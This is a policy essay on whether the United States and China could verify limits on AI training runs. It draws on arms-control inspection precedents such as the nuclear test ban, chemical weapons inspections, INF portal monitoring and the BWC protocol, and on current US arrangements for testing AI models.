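The 1963 dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year suggests that an engineer could not measure the lower limit in Coe and Vaynman's inequality.

An invented example shows why seismology could not settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose instruments record 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors visit sites at random. Three visits would have about a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have about a 55 per cent chance. Good inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious sites. Whether 28 per cent is enough would still depend on the stakes for the cheat and on how much risk the other government will accept, which cannot be measured with seismology.

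Daley takes the wider point from Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. In her account, evidence limits what anyone can reasonably claim, but politicians decide what counts as adequate. One argument at the time was about hiding nuclear tests in very large underground cavities, which muffle the shock. The method was real, and opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that made it easy to use, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity in secret and what would happen to a country that was caught.

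A compute threshold would lead to the same arguments. There would be disputes over how large an undeclared run the inspecting state must be able to detect, how soon it must detect it, and how to count a run split among several companies. Someone who opposes any agreement can present each new way of cheating as proof that verification has failed.

Coe and Vaynman disagree with scholars who treat domestic politics as the main obstacle. They think hawks can block agreements because the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe, so neither side will accept monitoring strong enough to satisfy the other's hawks. Both accounts are probably partly right. If politicians can keep raising *D_min*, an agreement can fail even when the instruments are good and the host has little to hide.

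### Daley's feedback loop

Daley's own argument is that these difficulties feed each other. A host worries about what its data will reveal and releases less of it. The inspecting state is then less sure that the host is complying. Opponents at home use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the host more worried about spying than before.

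Better technology can make this worse. Software that can detect a prohibited training run from chip records might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable a country's chips are. Records that look harmless today may reveal more when analyzed with the software of 2030, so a careful host will judge the risk of sharing them by the worst case. In the inequality, the host's fear lowers *D_max* and the critics' doubts raise *D_min*.

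Past cases make the loop plausible, but no AI agreement exists on which to test it. The loop stops if a round of access reduces doubt more than it increases fear, which past negotiators have sometimes achieved.

### Replies

The clearest example is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. In the second round of talks, the United States asked for access to only one production facility and devised a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their military was mostly protecting itself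 from embarrassment. Both sides signed knowing that some violations might go undetected.

The inequality can therefore shift. The hosts could tolerate more checking because the question was narrower and the instrument was better, and a political reassessment in Moscow helped. Better monitoring from outside can also remove the need for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened when satellites made it possible to verify the SALT I limits on missiles, after talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026), Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

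AI has no proven equivalent of the missile sensor. Daley wants monitoring designed so that the host can check exactly what leaves the building, but he cites evidence from only six limited tasks and calls success against a hostile state a conjecture. He also proposes joint testing before governments commit themselves. An international group of seismic experts spent two decades developing ideas that later went into the test-ban treaty's verification system. That pace is far too slow for AI, but the example shows that technical work can start before a political agreement. The exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend could include joint tests, if both governments kept them separate from bargaining over limits.

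Exchange works where each country would take the precaution anyway, but it is a much weaker basis for promises of restraint. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal each other's trade secrets online for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker had intended. Sheehan himself says that parallel work might not be enough, and that the two countries would then have to adapt quickly. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to begin discussing the pace of development in the September dialogue.

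A country that complies with a pause or a training threshold could lose months of progress. In two days of meetings, a Chinese scientist might convince American colleagues that her agency knows how to test a dangerous model, but she could not show them that no data centre in China had started an undeclared training run the week before.

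## Would China accept foreign inspectors?

Inspectors might find an undeclared training run, but only if the host let them in, and many Americans doubt that China ever would. Gallagher (2019) quotes several of them in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*. Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon strategist in the first Trump administration, called the Chinese "uninterested in meaningful steps" to reduce nuclear risks. Others blame a cultural preference for secrecy.

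These judgements are mostly about nuclear weapons, and China does keep its nuclear forces closed to inspectors. But international inspectors have visited Chinese chemical sites hundreds of times, and in 1996 China signed a treaty under which other countries could vote to send inspectors onto its territory against its wishes.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires members to declare any industrial plant that makes or uses certain chemicals that could go into weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty, then visit some of those plants.

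China had received 701 OPCW inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The government says there that no other member has declared more industrial facilities or received more inspections. *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (2025), from the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, puts the total number of inspections at more than 726 by July 2025.

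These are Beijing's own figures, but outside accounts fit them. Meier and Staack (2022), in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*, write that the OPCW carries out routine inspections in China without major problems. NTI's *China Chemical Overview* cites a 2008 Chinese report that counted 1,737 plants open to inspection, about a third of the world total. Even if inspectors never visited a plant twice, 508 visits would have covered fewer than a third of those plants. Inspectors visit only a sample, so any declared plant may receive a visit, but most rarely do.

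Besides the benefit to its reputation, China has a direct interest in an inspectorate with some authority, at least over the chemical weapons Japan left behind. Japanese forces abandoned large numbers of chemical munitions in China at the end of the Second World War, and the convention obliges Japan to pay for destroying them. The work has missed four deadlines, and in the white paper Beijing urges the OPCW to strengthen its supervision and verification of Japan's efforts.

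The United States suspected China of cheating despite the inspections. NTI traces how the US State Department's view changed. In its compliance report for 2001, the department concluded that China was actively researching offensive chemical weapons and had undeclared facilities and possibly an undeclared stockpile. By 2005 the department no longer had enough information to say whether the research programme existed. In 2010 it still could not confirm that China had fully declared its past activities, and cited a spill of nitrogen mustard, a blistering agent, at a pharmaceutical factory that should have declared it. In a report the following year, the department accepted China's declaration of its historical programme as accurate. In reports in the 2020s, the United States has instead raised concerns about Chinese research on drugs and toxins that could also serve as weapons.

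The accusations of 2001 concerned sites that China had allegedly left off its list, so visits to declared plants could not have settled them. The convention allows challenge inspections of such sites, but no member has ever requested one. The 701 visits therefore show that China will host scheduled inspections of civilian industry under common rules, but they are little evidence of how it would react if a rival named a building and asked to inspect it the next day.

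China has also resisted giving the inspectorate new powers. When OPCW members set up a team to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, China voted against paying for it from the regular budget. According to Meier and Staack, Beijing argued that the money would give the OPCW investigative powers "beyond the intergovernmental sphere". Russia protected Syria, so China may have voted as much for diplomatic reasons as on principle. But the vote is consistent with a preference for inspectors who report facts to governments and let them assign blame.

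### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a closer parallel to an agreement on training runs, because a violator would try to hide what it had done. Its negotiations are also a good guide to Chinese preferences. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a report from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, describes them as the first important talks on a multilateral disarmament treaty that China attended from start to finish.

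The treaty relies on a worldwide network of stations that record tremors, sound waves and radioactive particles. If the data or other evidence point to a secret explosion, a member can ask for an on-site inspection. Gallagher finds that China accepted the need for both the stations and the inspections but argued about who would control them.

China's main concern was unequal intelligence. The United States had reconnaissance satellites and other national technical means, while most countries, including China at that time, would depend on the international network. Chinese negotiators wanted the network to have its own imaging satellites, but the United States, which already had them, thought this a waste of money, and the proposal failed. China also wanted stricter rules for starting an inspection because it feared that powerful countries would use inspections to spy. A government with good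 satellites could choose a sensitive site and produce a suspicious picture of it, and China could not have done the same in return.

In the final year of talks, China gave way on several points so that negotiators could meet their deadline. It dropped its demand to exempt "peaceful" nuclear explosions, compromised on the criteria for approving inspections, and agreed that a request could be based on a country's own intelligence as well as on data from the network. Under the final text, an inspection needs the votes of at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council, so it would be blocked if 22 members voted against it or abstained.

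Neither China nor the United States has a veto under this rule, though both would have one under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues. On paper, China has therefore already accepted that it could be inspected on suspicion, possibly prompted by American satellite pictures, and could not block the inspection alone. Its negotiators made sure the accuser would first have to persuade a majority of the council. A member can also ask the suspected state to explain an ambiguous event before requesting an inspection, and the state has 48 hours to reply, according to the Arms Control Association.

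Signing put China at a disadvantage because it had carried out only 46 nuclear tests, compared with 1,030 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union and Russia, and so had much less data for designing or maintaining warheads without further explosions. In 1995 Alastair Iain Johnston, an American scholar of Chinese strategy, had predicted that China would cooperate enough to improve its image but would not commit itself in 1996 if this limited its deterrent. Gallagher cites China's decision to sign as evidence against that view. She thinks Chinese leaders signed because they believed the other nuclear powers were moving towards their idea of a small, purely retaliatory force, and because they wanted developing countries to see China as responsible.

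Nobody has tested this commitment. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and neither China nor the United States has done so. The US Senate rejected it in 1999. China has promised to ratify as soon as the United States does, and Gallagher reports that Beijing came to see American democracy as producing unreliable partners as a result of the experience. A Chinese negotiator on AI would have reason to ask whether Congress would approve an agreement and whether the next president would keep it.

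The monitoring stations are already working. According to the white paper, five Chinese stations that measure tremors or radioactivity have been certified since December 2016, including ones in Lanzhou, Guangzhou and Beijing. A station at Kunming that detects very low-frequency sound followed in August 2025. Global Times (2025) reported that Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation (CTBTO), attended a ceremony launching the certification of two more, in Xi'an and Shanghai. The treaty provides for CTBTO staff to visit stations to check the equipment and its communication links. According to the CTBTO, China also agreed to host a workshop on inspection techniques in Yangzhou in 2013.

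China has therefore accepted instruments on its soil that serve an international organisation and that foreign staff may check. Such instruments can be powerful. When North Korea carried out a small nuclear test in 2006, 20 stations detected it even though the network was only 60 per cent complete, as the organisation's then head recalls in a comment printed in Johnson (2009), *Unfinished Business*. But a seismometer records ground motion and reveals nothing about what happens inside nearby buildings. Equipment that measured the workload of a Chinese AI cluster would come much closer to revealing something valuable. The slow pace is also discouraging. The Kunming station was installed in 2013 and was not certified until 12 years later.

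A recent dispute over alleged secret nuclear tests shows why inspectors may still need to visit sites that are monitored remotely. New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* argues that the American allegations are credible because a state could muffle a blast in a cavity. It cites a 2002 finding that the monitoring network can identify a blast of one kiloton or more with high confidence if nobody has taken special steps to conceal it. Inspectors could help settle allegations about smaller or muffled blasts, but nobody can send them until the treaty is in force.

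### Civilian nuclear plants

China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and, according to its Foreign Ministry, voluntarily placed its civilian nuclear facilities under the agency's inspection system, known as safeguards. In a *voluntary-offer agreement*, a recognised nuclear power lists the facilities it is willing to open, excluding weapons sites, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect.

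In 1998 China signed an Additional Protocol, which extends what a state reports to the International Atomic Energy Agency and what inspectors may see. In early 2002 it became the first nuclear-weapon state to complete the domestic steps for its protocol to take effect. China, like the other recognised nuclear-weapon states, could choose which of the standard protocol's measures to accept.

The commercial gains were large. Gallagher links China's decision to join the agency to its talks with Washington about nuclear cooperation, which began in 1981. The United States later made membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition for fully implementing the resulting agreement, and China's nuclear industry was eager for its government to join. But Gallagher does not think trade alone would have been enough. China had rejected the treaty in 1968 because its two classes of member discriminated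 against developing countries, and it joined in 1992 only after Washington and Moscow had begun to cut their own arsenals.

Nuclear safeguards in China are a weaker precedent for AI than the chemical inspections are. In a country without nuclear weapons, an inspector checks whether the host is diverting uranium or plutonium to a bomb. China may lawfully build nuclear weapons, so an inspector at one of its reactors could find little that would damage its military position.

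### The nuclear arsenal

China publishes no official count of its warheads and has stayed out of American and Russian agreements that limit nuclear forces. In the white paper, the government says each country should decide on nuclear transparency "voluntarily", based on its own circumstances. It considers openness about intentions the most useful kind at present, and its main example is its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

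Fu Cong, who headed the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, gave the reason more directly. He listed threats to China's ability to retaliate, including American missile defences and the possible deployment of intermediate-range missiles in Asia. In those conditions, he said, "you can't expect China to be both transparent in doctrine and transparent in numbers" (quoted by Meier and Staack).

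Disclosures that help an enemy find missiles are more dangerous for a country with fewer of them. Suppose a country has 200 missiles and an enemy can find and destroy 80 per cent of them. The 40 that survive may be enough to deter an attack. If disclosures raise the enemy's success rate to 98 per cent, only four survive, and missile defences might stop those. A country with 2,000 missiles would still have 40 left after the same disclosures. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the smaller force has a much lower *D_max*, the most monitoring a host can safely allow.

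The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* adds that greater openness might not be good news, because it could mean that China was giving up its defensive posture. But it also reads the white paper as a tacit admission that China is enlarging its arsenal. If secrecy protects a small force, a larger one should be easier to disclose, so the coming years will test whether this is China's real reason for secrecy.

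China has taken some small steps toward transparency, but none involves foreign inspection. It has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, and in September 2024 it warned several countries before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. At a 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Meier and Staack, it opposed new commitments on transparency for weeks but withdrew its objection to compromise wording on the second-to-last day.

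Distrust of American motives strengthens the refusal. Gallagher describes visits between the two militaries in the 1990s, when the United States opened sensitive sites and gave detailed briefings, hoping China would do the same. China let senior American officers into installations that no American had seen before, but the Americans found this inadequate. Chinese officers thought the Americans' real purpose was to gather intelligence and intimidate them, and considered it dangerous and embarrassing for a much weaker country to show as much as the United States did. Carnegie Endowment (2020) describes a long-standing Chinese suspicion that strong countries impose arms control on weak ones.

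### Two arrangements with American regulators

The inspectors in the chemical and nuclear cases work for international bodies. Two other arrangements involve officials of the US government or its regulators, which is closer to what a bilateral AI agreement might require.

American law requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit companies listed on US stock exchanges, including Chinese companies. For more than a decade China refused to give the board full access, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that would bar Chinese companies from American exchanges if the board could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row. The two sides signed a protocol in August 2022.

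The two regulators described the agreement differently. The American board stressed that it alone would choose which firms and audits to examine, and that its inspectors would see complete working papers and interview staff. China's securities regulator called the arrangement reciprocal and stressed that the Americans would receive papers through Chinese officials, who would also take part in interviews. The inspections took place that autumn in Hong Kong, and in December the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. Two weeks before the agreement, PetroChina, Sinopec and other large state-owned companies had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure probably reduced what American inspectors could ask to see in later years, and may have made the agreement easier for Beijing to accept.

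The other arrangement is more directly relevant to chips. When the US Commerce Department licenses the export of a sensitive product, its officers may visit the buyer to confirm that the product is where it should be and that the buyer is using it as promised. These *end-use checks* need the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce, which had often delayed them. In October 2022 the United States announced that buyers would face much tighter export restrictions if their government kept preventing checks. More visits followed, and in August 2023 the department removed 27 Chinese organisations from its list of buyers it had been unable to verify.

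In both cases China refused or delayed until its companies faced a specific loss if it kept refusing. These episodes show that American officials can inspect Chinese firms even when secrecy is a serious concern. But they date from 2022 and 2023, and the dispute over chips has become much worse since then. Both arrangements also mainly met American demands, whereas an AI agreement would have to let Chinese inspectors examine something equally important in the United States.

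### What Beijing says about verification, and about AI

Chinese experts do not object to verification as such. Gallagher finds a consensus among Chinese security experts that verification is an "integral part" of an arms control treaty. *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Zhao, 2022) examines mainstream Chinese thinking and practice from public sources. However, measures these experts accept in a binding treaty may be unacceptable to them as stand-alone acts of transparency. This helps explain why the Chinese government agreed to inspections under the test ban but refused to disclose the size of its arsenal.

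She also says that American officials expected trust to grow out of successful cooperation on specific problems, while Chinese officials wanted the two governments to clarify their intentions and agree on principles first, and expected practical cooperation to follow. Dong's argument that proof should come before trust therefore departs from an older Chinese habit as well as from American advice.

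China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set out its current position on verification in *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025), a statement to the United Nations about nuclear disarmament. The ministry supports technical research on verification but insists that verification measures "must be coupled to" specific treaties. It rejects any universal template and wants experts to begin with easier tasks and work by consensus. Applied to AI, this position would favour agreeing on a rule before designing the inspection. It could also serve as a reason to put off technical work indefinitely, since engineers would have to wait for diplomats to agree on the rule.

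In the white paper, China supports an "internationally verifiable" ban on producing material for nuclear weapons, and a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention. It has not had to give up much for either position so far. Pakistan has blocked talks on the production ban for decades, and Meier and Staack report that many observers wonder whether China encourages the obstruction. China could have joined a moratorium on producing the material without waiting for Pakistan, but it successfully resisted calls for one at the 2022 review conference.

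The white paper also has a chapter on new technologies, which the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* identifies as a major change from earlier editions. The part on AI covers only military uses. The government calls for human control of weapons and an international framework open to all countries, and it opposes "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", an apparent reference to export controls. The text mentions quality control and systems for responding to risk, but not inspections, declarations of chips or training runs, or foreign tests of models.

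Its section on cyberspace, where the government asserts a country's right to exercise jurisdiction over information infrastructure and data on its territory, could matter more to a data centre inspection. A state can invite inspectors without giving up jurisdiction, as China does at its chemical plants, but an official who wanted to refuse them could quote this passage. The laws on data and state secrets would give further grounds for refusal.

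Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* finds that China's principles have limited practical effect because they lack operational detail and commitments on verification. It also finds that Beijing prefers universal rules, which makes it less willing to join smaller initiatives outside the United Nations. An AI agency founded by two countries would be such an initiative, but China does negotiate bilaterally when it sees a benefit, as its arrangements with Russia and with American regulators show.

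### When China has said yes

The cases differ in whether the United States carried the same duty and in who decided where the inspectors would go.

| What outsiders would check | Same duty for the United States | Who chooses the site | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical industry | Yes | International inspectors, from declared plants | Accepts regular visits |
| Suspected nuclear tests | Yes, once the treaty is in force | 30 of 51 council members | Signed, never tested |
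| Civilian nuclear plants | Yes, also by voluntary offer | International agency, from a list China supplies | Accepts visits |
| Nuclear arsenal | Yes, but with a larger force | Not negotiated | Refuses |
| Audit papers | In principle | American regulator | Agreed under threat of delisting |
| Use of American exports | No | US officials, with Chinese consent | Cooperated more under threat of restrictions |

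Equal duties seem to make agreement easier but do not guarantee it. Meier and Staack think China will not accept limits on its weapons unless the United States faces similar ones. China accepted less equal terms from American regulators only because Washington could inflict a loss that Beijing considered worse than opening the papers and admitting the visitors. In theory, the United States could use access to chips to apply similar pressure in an AI agreement. But relying on such pressure would confirm the suspicion that arms control is for the weak, and MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the talks.

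China has also been more willing to accept inspections when it could predict what inspectors would see. It supplies the lists of chemical plants and reactors. In the test-ban talks, where it could not know in advance which site another country would name, it fought for a high voting threshold to approve inspections. An AI agreement would follow the easier pattern if it began with visits to declared civilian data centres rather than challenge inspections, which China has the least record of accepting.

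The most important condition is probably that inspection does not expose China's main military secrets, and it is unclear whether AI is one of them. If Beijing regards a large cluster as a kind of factory, the chemical precedent suggests it could admit inspectors under common rules. If it regards the cluster as a strategic asset in which it is behind, it has the motive for secrecy that Fu Cong described. The analogy with missiles is imperfect, since an enemy that learns how many chips China has cannot use the number to disarm it. Washington could still use the number to judge whether its export controls were working and where to tighten them.

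Beijing already publicly supports "global governance", so more statements of that kind would not show which view prevails. A Chinese proposal for what counts as a declarable training run would be more telling, because China's own doctrine ties verification to a specific rule. Letting a mixed team visit one ordinary commercial data centre in China, in return for a visit to an American one, would test the precedent of chemical weapons inspections with little at stake. So would letting a jointly built measuring device run there for a few months and send its readings abroad, as the test-ban stations do.

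A Chinese refusal would be informative only if the American offer was real. If Beijing declined even after Washington opened a comparable site on identical terms, the claim that China will not accept inspectors for AI would have much better support than it has now. China might also agree to the visit but reject any procedure for undeclared sites. The two countries could then use the reference agreement to check only the runs that China chose to report, and American intelligence would have to look for any others.

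## Would the United States open its AI companies to inspection?

American companies own most of the country's frontier models and the data centres that train them. For an exchange of visits, the federal government would also need either their permission to bring in Chinese inspectors or a law that overrides a refusal. Congress has passed laws to carry out inspections under a chemical weapons treaty and a nuclear agreement, and both laws contain exceptions that Chinese negotiators would want to copy or remove.

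### The conditions Congress set

American chemical companies must admit the same international inspectorate that visits Chinese plants. A 1998 law on these visits, included in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, lets inspectors examine anything on the premises that bears on compliance, including records and production processes. If an owner refuses a routine visit, a judge must promptly issue a warrant once the government has sworn to certain facts. Obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal.

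Congress attached several conditions:

- The President may refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security.
- Samples that inspectors collect may not leave the United States for analysis.
- An FBI agent accompanies nearly every team. Officials from the environmental and workplace safety regulators may not, presumably so that a company need not fear an unrelated fine.
- Research, pricing, sales, patent and personnel data are off limits unless the convention requires them.
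- The President may object to an individual inspector who poses a risk to "the national security or economic well-being of the United States", and no court can review his decision.

The power to refuse inspections would do the most damage to an AI agreement, because if both countries had it, each could keep inspectors out of the one building that mattered. The exemption for research data would also cause trouble, since a frontier training run is research. An AI agreement would have to name the records that inspectors need, or companies could withhold most of them.

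A challenge inspection is harder still to arrange, and nobody has ever tried the U.S. procedure for one. If the owner withholds consent, the U.S. Code requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. The government must show the judge the evidence or reasons that the accusing country supplied, and include them in its notice to the owner. China would therefore have to tell an American court, and the company it suspected, why it thought a data centre was hiding something. The evidence would probably come from intelligence that Beijing would rather keep secret.

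The nuclear exceptions are broader. Like China, the United States voluntarily opens civilian nuclear sites to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It does so under an agreement that took effect in 1980 and a later Additional Protocol. Both let it exclude activities with "direct national security significance", according to a State Department analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduces the clause for companies that have to report under the protocol.

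Congress added its own limits in 2006. The U.S. Code bars inspectors from every current or former Defense or Energy Department site of national security significance, and requires American officials to accompany them everywhere else. A similar national security exclusion in an AI agreement could cover any commercial data centre that works for the Pentagon.

The 2006 law also restricts environmental sampling, in which inspectors test the surroundings for traces of nuclear activity. The President may allow it only if the agency needs it to help find secret nuclear work in countries without nuclear weapons. Congress specified that "setting a good example of cooperation" does not count as a reason. A reciprocal AI agreement would require the opposite attitude, since the United States would accept Chinese inspectors mainly so that China would accept American ones.

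### A protocol rejected partly to protect trade secrets

In 2001 the United States rejected an inspection system that it had spent more than six years negotiating. The system was a draft protocol that would have added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention, which had none. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other members in Geneva that Washington could not support the text and that no amendment would fix it. Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks then collapsed.

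The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argued that inspectors would find very little. Almost any sizeable biology laboratory could do weapons work, so thousands of American facilities, perhaps tens of thousands, could be relevant. Governments would declare an almost random selection of facilities, inspectors would visit a random sample of those, and most visits would go to countries unlikely to cheat.

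Mahley thought this small benefit did not justify the risk to companies. A plant's overall capacity can reveal the size of its market and its likely profits, and the arrangement of its equipment can reveal why it is efficient. Because such information looks ordinary, a company would have to hide a great deal to protect it, and inspectors might still infer the secrets from what they could see. Hiding so much might also look suspicious. A competitor could also make a false accusation, which the company could answer only at some cost. Mahley was also concerned about military secrets, since the United States had the most extensive biological defence programme of any country in the talks.

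In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001) called the decision "a huge mistake based on illogical assessments". The rejection remains awkward for American diplomats because China still says it supports a binding protocol, and can cite 2001 whenever Washington describes China as the country that refuses inspection.

Only part of Mahley's argument applies to AI. He contrasted biology with chemistry, where inspections worked because the important ingredients are made in relatively few, recognisable plants. Large AI clusters are more like the chemical plants. The illustrative run under the reference agreement needs 35,000 chips, and few buildings hold that many. Every inspection under a two-country agreement would also take place in a country the other has reason to watch.

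His commercial objection applies at least as strongly to AI, where a company's computing capacity is a good indicator of its prospects. But he was answering delegations that saw trade secrets as a problem for "only a few advanced countries". China now has AI companies with trade secrets to protect, so its negotiators have more reason to want the same protections than those delegations did.

### Soviet inspectors in Utah

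For nearly 13 years, the United States let a rival's inspectors keep watch outside a private company's factory. The 1987 INF missile treaty allowed each side to post up to 30 people at one of the other's missile plants and monitor it around the clock. The Soviet Union chose Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, near Salt Lake City, where Hercules had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. Monitoring began in the summer of 1988 and ended when the treaty's inspection rights expired on 31 May 2001, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

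The plant was still making other rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes a two-mile double fence built around the site, with one road out for any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile or its largest stage. The inspectors could patrol the fence, watch everything that left and inspect cargo above an agreed size. American escorts went with them "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more", in the words of Lajoie, the general in charge.

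Almost every right in the treaty was mutual, so whatever the Americans demanded at Votkinsk, the Soviet plant they monitored, affected what they had to allow at Magna, Utah. But the two countries did not have to use their rights equally. Both could install an X-ray scanner to examine missiles. The Americans built one at Votkinsk, and the Soviets decided not to install one at Magna.

Hercules had less to lose from inspection than an AI company would. It had stopped making Pershing motors in June 1987, a year before the treaty took effect. It was also a defence contractor, so the government asking it to cooperate was probably its most important customer. The Federation of American Scientists notes that no other American defence plant was ever under continuous Soviet inspection. A second treaty, START, gave Moscow the right to monitor another Utah missile plant, but that right lapsed in April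 2001, after production there ended. In 2007 the United States still had monitors at Votkinsk, while Russia had none in the United States.

Inspection at the gate also suited missiles. A missile stage is too large to leave a factory unnoticed, so inspectors could do their job without learning how Hercules made its motors. A trained model, however, can leave a data centre through a cable. Monitors at the entrance could count the chips going in, but they couldn't tell what those chips were computing.

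### What AI companies already allow

American officials already have closer access to frontier models than the Soviets had to Hercules's production lines. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024 with the body that is now CAISI, which has since renegotiated them. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Companies often hand over versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do without them. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

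Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment for their potential to help spread nuclear or radiological weapons, according to Asia Society. Anthropic and the department also developed a tool to detect dangerous nuclear requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers. They have therefore worked together for more than two years without either giving up control of its secrets.

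*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a White House executive order of 2 June 2026, says that developers may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified assessment of their cyber capabilities. The order provides for confidentiality and protection of companies' intellectual property, and does not authorise compulsory licensing.

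Officials had 60 days to work out the framework's details. In August one of them said it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the administration did not publish it. In mid-October Conner (2026) was still asking, in *The Many Open Questions*, which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

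The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) offers some support, citing reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of users. If Washington has that much informal influence, it could probably also press companies to cooperate with a verification agreement. But China would have less reason to rely on this than on a law, because the next president might not keep up the pressure.

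Companies have also promised to let in private examiners. In September 2026 Anthropic said it would embed outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the one-page document calls for internal controls on models during training and use, a team to check that the controls work, independent outside review and board oversight. It is unclear how far the companies have carried out either promise. The accord is voluntary, though Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that such commitments can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

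### Why Chinese inspectors would be different

A company can sue an American auditor who breaks a contract, and an American official who leaks a secret may face prosecution. The June order mentions protection against insider risk, so its drafters did not assume that every American official could be trusted with a frontier model. But a Chinese inspector would go home to a country where the company's strongest foreign competitors work and where an American court could do very little.

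American policy has also restricted foreigners' access to models. In 2026 the administration told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) reports. Asia Society says the Fable 5 order was based on export control rules and a fear that foreign adversaries could bypass the model's safeguards. A government that kept foreigners from using these models would have to change its policy considerably before it gave Chinese officials access to the computers that trained them.

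No existing law obliges an AI company to admit foreign inspectors. International chemical weapons inspectors can enter private plants because the United States joined a treaty and Congress then provided for warrants. The country still had no comprehensive federal AI law in October 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Until Congress passes a similar inspection law for AI, a president can offer Beijing access only to sites whose owners volunteer.

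Owners would probably worry most about the model weights. At two bytes per parameter, the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example would take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. But inspectors would not need a copy of the model to check the size of training runs, which is what the reference agreement covers. They would not need customer data either, though on a shared cluster it may be on the machines they want to examine.

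Training methods, such as the choice of data and techniques for getting more out of each chip, are harder to protect. An engineer who understands one of these can remember it, and the company cannot get the idea back. Companies would also have to reveal some of their plans, because the agreement requires them to declare large training runs in advance. A competitor who saw a declaration would know roughly when to expect a new model and how much computing had gone into it. American companies would want only governments to see the declarations, and would doubt that Beijing could resist sharing them with Chinese laboratories. Chinese companies would have the same doubt about Washington.

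### Could an American body inspect and report to Beijing?

Much of this risk would disappear if Americans did the inspecting and sent China only their findings. CAISI might report, for example, that a declared run used between 1 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that the rest of the cluster did no large-scale training that month. CAISI now tests models, so it would need new skills and legal powers to measure training runs. The chemical inspection law already applies this idea on a small scale by requiring samples to stay in the United States and allowing only laboratory results to go abroad.

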